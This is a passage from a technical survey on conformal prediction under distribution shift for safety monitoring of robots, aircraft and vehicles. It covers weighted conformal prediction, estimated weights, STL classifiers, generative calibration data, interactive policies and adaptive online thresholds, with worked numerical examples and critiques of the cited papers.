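| Score | −1.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | calm | calm | calm | windy | calm | calm | windy | calm | windy |
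| Weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Running total | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 7 | 9 |

The new run also has a weight, but its score is still unknown, so the method treats the score as infinite. The threshold C is the smallest score at which the running total of the weights reaches a fraction 1 − δ of the total weight. For a calm new run, the total weight is 9.5. With δ = 0.2, the running total must reach 7.6, so C = 4.0. For a windy new run, the total weight is 11 and the running total must reach 8.8, so C is again 4.0. Without weights, C would be 2.5. With δ = 0.1, a windy run gets no finite bound, because the running total would have to reach 9.9 and the weights of the runs with known scores add up to less than that.

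The proof follows the usual counting argument, except that it weights the runs instead of counting them equally. Suppose we know the ten runs but not which is the new one. Without a shift, each is equally likely to be the new run, but under covariate shift the probability is proportional to the run's weight. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − δ for a shift of any size, as long as every condition in deployment can also occur in calibration. In the example, the total variation between the two wind distributions is 1/3, and a budget of that size would give no finite bound at δ = 0.2. Reweighting can also lower the threshold when deployment is easier than the simulation, whereas a budget never lowers it.

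Weighting the runs reduces the effective sample size. A common rule of thumb estimates this size as (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 81/13.5 = 6 for the nine runs. In the experiments of Tibshirani and colleagues, coverage with weighting varied about as much as coverage without weighting on a sample of the effective size.

Reweighting the calibration runs would not work for the robot arm experiment described earlier, because in some deployment runs the box starts where it does not start in any calibration run.

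### Estimating the weights

An engineer who does not know the ratio can estimate it by training a classifier to tell deployment inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability p of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels. This requires deployment inputs but not their outcomes.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this weighting on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise with five inputs, using 5,000 random splits and a coverage target of 90%. Average coverage was 90.2% without a shift and fell to 82.2% when they resampled the test data to create one. Using the true weights raised it to 90.8%, and weights estimated by logistic regression or by random forests gave 91.0%. The shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes, so this was a favourable case. The random forests sometimes gave a probability of exactly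 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers limited all probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

Five inputs are few compared with a trajectory of hundreds of states. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that correct coverage requires the high-dimensional ratio to be exact or well approximated. When a low-dimensional variable causes the whole shift, Tibshirani and colleagues suggest using the ratio for that variable instead. For example, if wind speed is the only cause, its ratio equals the ratio for whole trajectories, so the engineer can estimate it from wind speed alone.

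Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, bound the loss from estimated weights. Scale the estimated weights ŵ so that their average over the calibration distribution is 1. Coverage then falls short of 1 − δ by at most

½ · (average of |ŵ(X) − w(X)| over the calibration distribution).

Errors in the estimated weights can lower coverage by up to the total variation distance between the real distribution of deployment inputs and the distribution that the weights imply. For example, if the engineer estimates the share of windy flights as 60% when it is really 66.7%, coverage can drop by up to 6.7 percentage points. Estimation error therefore acts like a remaining shift, and an engineer who can bound it could add that bound to a total variation budget.

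### Weights for learned STL classifiers

In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) learn STL formulas from labelled trajectories. One formula learned from a naval surveillance dataset is "eventually[25, 26] x ≤ 38.6 and always[11, 12] y ≥ 24.1". The sign of its robustness classifies behaviour as normal or anomalous.

For a label Y of +1 or −1, the score is −Y · ρ(x), which is positive when the formula misclassifies the trajectory x. The method outputs every label whose score is at most C. If the robustness ρ(x) is 2, the label +1 has score −2 and the label −1 has score 2. With C = 0.5, the method outputs only +1. With C = 3, it outputs both labels, so the classification is undecided.

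The procedure has four steps:

1. Learn a formula from trajectories collected under nominal conditions.
2. Refine it on a small labelled set from deployment, with a penalty on the difference between the two distributions of robustness values.
3. Estimate each calibration trajectory's weight by comparing its distance to the kth nearest training trajectory with its distance to the kth nearest deployment trajectory, and clip extreme values.
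4. Use the weighted quantile of the calibration scores as C.

Covariate shift is a natural assumption for this task, because the input is the whole trajectory and the label depends only on it. It is less natural for a runtime monitor, where the future states are part of the outcome. In the F-16 example, the extra noise also affects the future heights, so the outcome changes even when the observed heights are the same.

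The coverage guarantee requires the exact ratio, and the paper does not bound the error of the clipped nearest-neighbour weights. Its threshold formula also omits the new trajectory's own weight. With nine equally weighted runs and δ = 0.05, the formula returns the largest score, which covers only 90% of new runs. The omission hardly matters for large samples with even weights, but it can matter when a few weights dominate.

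Wang and colleagues tested the method on the naval data and on a robot placing a block in a basket. In deployment, the refined formula's misclassification rate was close to that of a formula learned directly from deployment data (0.07 against 0.05 for the naval data, and 0.015 against 0.0125 for the robot). The same table lists other rates above 1, so it is unclear which figures are fractions and which are percentages. Refinement also made the output sets smaller. Weighting contributed little, since the curves for weighted and ordinary conformal prediction nearly coincide. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because refinement had already aligned the two score distributions. The experiment therefore supports refining the formula but gives little evidence about reweighting. An engineer with labelled deployment trajectories could also set some of them aside for ordinary calibration.

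### A budget for what the weights miss

Reweighting cannot correct a simulator that is wrong about what happens in a given wind. Ai and Ren therefore use reweighting only for the change in the inputs, which can be of any size, and assume that the distribution of Y given X changes by an f-divergence of at most ε at almost every value of X. The threshold is the weighted quantile at level g⁻¹(1−δ), the same raised level as in the theorem of Cauchois and colleagues. With exact weights, coverage is at least 1 − δ. The method reduces to weighted conformal prediction when ε = 0 and to the ordinary robust method when all weights are equal.

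In the wind example, a total variation budget of 0.05 for simulator error raises the level from 80% to 85%. C stays at 4.0 for a calm run, but a windy run has no finite bound because the running total would have to reach 9.35.

The advantage is easiest to see with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence between joint distributions is the divergence between the inputs plus the average divergence between the outcomes given the inputs, so a single budget has to cover the sum. In Ai and Ren's simulation with 50 inputs and a target of 90%, the inputs contributed up to 0.64 nats and the outcomes only 0.01. By the formulas for the robust bound, a budget of 0.65 nats requires about 17,000 calibration runs for a finite threshold, but the experiment used 1,000. A budget of 0.01 nats, which covers only the outcomes, raises the level from 90% to just 93.7%.

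The results match this calculation. The ordinary robust method often returned infinite intervals. Coverage fell below 90% for both ordinary and weighted conformal prediction, and was almost exactly 90% for Ai and Ren's method when ε had its true value. The pattern was the same on three datasets from real studies, where the target was 80%. One of these studies used census data from New York to predict incomes in South Dakota. Weighting alone improved coverage there but did not reach the target, so either the relationship between income and the inputs must also have changed, or the weights must have contained errors.

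A second version of the method also fits a model of how the scores depend on the inputs. Its coverage loss depends on the product of the error in the weights and the error in this model, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. The loss is therefore small if the sample is large and either the weights or the model is accurate.

Ai and Ren did not study trajectories, but their theorem holds for any score, including the direct method's. An engineer could compute the weights from weather records and reserve the budget ε for simulator error. The budget is still difficult to justify, because the engineer cannot learn about outcomes from deployment inputs alone. It also has to cover the error at each wind speed separately, so a simulator that is poor only in the strongest winds still requires a large ε.

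### Calibration data from a generative model

When the deployment condition is observable, another option is to generate calibration data for it. *When Environments Shift* does this for a vehicle that must avoid other moving agents. It trains a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples in many small steps, on data from several conditions. The model can then generate the errors of a trajectory predictor for a given condition, such as a traffic density.

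During operation, the vehicle measures the condition and generates K sets of prediction errors for it. The score is the largest normalised error over all agents, times and prediction steps. Because generated errors differ from real ones, a robust correction r raises the threshold. A planner then keeps the vehicle far enough from every region where another agent might be. If r is large enough and the planner finds a solution at every step, the vehicle avoids collisions throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ.

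The correction has to cover everything the diffusion model gets wrong. For example, real errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur together. If the model draws them independently, their maximum has a different distribution, and r must allow for the difference. The paper gives a formula for r based on the model's training error, but the formula bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is a root-mean-square displacement. By Chebyshev's inequality, a root-mean-square displacement of 0.1 still allows up to 4% of the values to move by more than 0.5. The planner in the experiments uses the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which limits every displacement, so the formula alone does not justify the correction.

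The planner was tested in ORCA, a simulator of agents that avoid one another, with a car and two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. In the ten test environments, the obstacles' destinations were shifted sideways in steps of 0.03 and the obstacles were slightly faster. The diffusion model was trained on data from only five of these environments. The car estimated the condition from the obstacles' average sideways speed during a short initial period. The target was 90%.

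| Planner | Result when planning only once, at the start |
|---|---|
| Calibrated on one fixed condition, uncorrected | frequent safety violations |
| Generated data for the observed condition, uncorrected | some safety violations |
| Generated data, with r estimated from test data | near-perfect safety, coverage at target in all ten environments |
| Generated data, with r from the formula | near-perfect safety, coverage at target in all ten environments |

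In the comparison, matching the condition was not enough without the correction. When the planner replanned at every step, collisions became rarer even for the uncorrected versions, but their prediction regions still fell short of the target coverage. Collision rates alone would therefore not have revealed that the conformal bound failed. The paper presents these results in plots without exact rates.

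Each planning step took just under half a second to compute when generating 500 to 1,000 samples, compared with 42 milliseconds for the planner alone. The authors consider this fast enough, but the simulated car acts every 0.125 seconds, so it would have to reuse samples or plan less often.

The constraint in these experiments is a simple "always" formula, which requires the distance to every agent to be large enough at all times. The prediction regions hold jointly over time, so the state-level method could in principle use them for other STL formulas. The experiments cover only collision avoidance, and the paper leaves the case where other agents react to the vehicle's plan to future work.

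### When other agents react to a new policy

A pedestrian may walk differently when a car drives closer, so a new driving policy can change the distribution of the pedestrian's trajectories. Data collected under the old policy then no longer match that distribution. Standard weighted conformal prediction does not cover this case. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that standard covariate shift assumes a deployment distribution that does not depend on the calibration data. In the driving example, the calibration data determine the safety distance, which determines the policy, which changes the pedestrian's behaviour.

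Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, change the policy in small, controlled steps. The score is the pedestrian's largest deviation from a fixed predicted path, and the planner avoids a tube of radius r around that path. Each episode works as follows:

1. Run the current policy n times and compute a high quantile q of the scores.
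2. Choose a new radius r′ that is at least q + S · (change in policy). The change in policy is the largest change in the control input at any step, and S limits how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit of that change.
3. Compute the policy for r′ and use it in the next episode.

The new radius depends on the new policy, which in turn depends on the radius. The authors solve this either by a numerical search or by assuming that the policy changes by at most U per unit of radius. With κ = S · U < 1, the smallest valid radius when q ≤ r is

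r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

In the quadcopter simulation, κ was 0.6, the first radius was 8 metres and the first quantile was 1.31 metres. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/(1 + 0.6) = 3.82 metres. Setting it directly to 1.31 metres would have ignored the reaction to the new policy.

The guarantee is calibration-conditional. With 95% confidence over the n runs of one episode, the next policy is safe with probability at least 90%. To reach this confidence with 200 runs, the method raises the quantile level from 90% to 98.7%. The confidence applies to each update separately. Over 20 updates, the 5% risks could add up to 100%, so a guarantee for the whole sequence would need much higher confidence for each update.

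The guarantee also assumes that the first radius is safe, that the planner finds a solution, and that S is valid. The last assumption is the most restrictive because it excludes sudden reactions. If a pedestrian uses the car's speed to decide whether to cross, a tiny change in speed can reverse the decision and move the pedestrian's path by several metres, so no useful S exists. The paper also describes how to estimate S from data, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as the estimate.

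One simulation had a car and a pedestrian, with 1,000 runs per episode. The pedestrian moved smoothly away from the car, but the predictor did not account for this. The radius settled at about 0.78, and both the tube coverage (the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed in the tube) and the share of safe runs were at the 90% target. Recalibrating without the term for the policy change led to tube coverage near zero in the early episodes. Two methods that kept their first quantile used a radius of about 0.54, and their coverage also collapsed.

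The quadcopter simulation is weaker evidence. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre, tube coverage stayed above 90%, and the reward for progress towards the goal rose from 1.6 to 2.68. But all the compared methods avoided every collision, because the other five quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The theory also does not fully cover this experiment. The convergence theorem requires κ < 1/3. The experiment uses the largest of the five quadcopters' quantiles instead of a quantile of the largest error, so the bound holds for each quadcopter but not for all five at once.

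The theorem allows any safety function of whole trajectories, so negated STL robustness would qualify. Both experiments use only a minimum distance.

### Adjusting the threshold online

If the system runs repeatedly and the operator learns each outcome, the threshold can follow the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep a working failure level δ_t and update it after every prediction:

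δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the bound failed and 0 if it held, and γ is a step size, set to 0.005 in the experiments. With a target of δ = 0.1, each success raises the working level by 0.0005 and each failure lowers it by 0.0045. A lower level means a higher threshold. The method needs no shift budget, because the outcomes show whether the current threshold is too low.

The guarantee makes no assumption about the data. Once δ_t drops below zero, the threshold is infinite and the bound cannot fail, so δ_t rises again. By the same reasoning it cannot rise far above 1. Adding up all the updates then shows that after T predictions the share of failures differs from δ by at most

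(max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ) / (γT).

For δ₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 predictions the share of failures could still be as high as 28%, and it takes 18,100 predictions to guarantee a share within one percentage point of the target.

Gibbs and Candès applied the method to daily stock volatility. They show results for four stocks, chosen from twelve because a fixed level clearly failed on them. With the fixed level, coverage moved far from the 90% target, as it did for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage, averaged over 500-day windows, stayed within the range expected from chance.

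A failure rate averaged over time does not limit the probability that a bound fails on any one run. For example, a monitor could repeatedly report an infinite threshold for nine runs and a threshold of minus infinity for the tenth. Exactly 10% of its bounds would fail, but the failure of every tenth bound would be certain in advance. A robust conformal bound rules this out because it limits the probability of failure on the next run for every distribution within the budget.

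The adaptive method also has to observe failures before it can react. If conditions suddenly require a working level of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the level has to fall by 0.09, which takes at least 20 failures. That may be acceptable for stock forecasts, but 20 failures are too many to accept for recalibration in an aircraft, even though a failed bound does not necessarily mean a crash.

A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), bounds how far the working level is from the best one over shorter periods, under a smoothness assumption on the scores. Unlike the earlier result of this kind, it does not require the size of the shift to be known in advance.

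Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, switch a robot to a cautious policy when its predicted risk plus a threshold is too high. They adjust the threshold directly after each outcome. They acknowledge that this guarantees coverage only in the long run, not at each step. Their result also assumes the robot is "eventually safe", meaning that its error rate falls below the target if the threshold stays high for long enough, for instance because the robot slows down.

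In their highway simulation, a run ended after a collision or after 40 seconds. The authors trained the policies at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second and then raised the speed limit:

| Speed range (m/s) | Fast policy: average duration | Fast policy: average speed | Switching policy: average duration | Switching policy: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 33.6 s | 29.0 m/s | 38.7 s | 24.2 m/s |
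| 20–40 | 19.4 s | 35.1 m/s | 37.8 s | 23.9 m/s |
| 20–50 | 13.3 s | 36.0 m/s | 34.9 s | 25.3 m/s |

The switching policy avoided collisions for much longer, mainly by driving more slowly. At the same collision frequency, it drove faster than policies based on other uncertainty estimates. Some runs still ended early, and the long-run guarantee does not limit the probability of an early end in any particular run.
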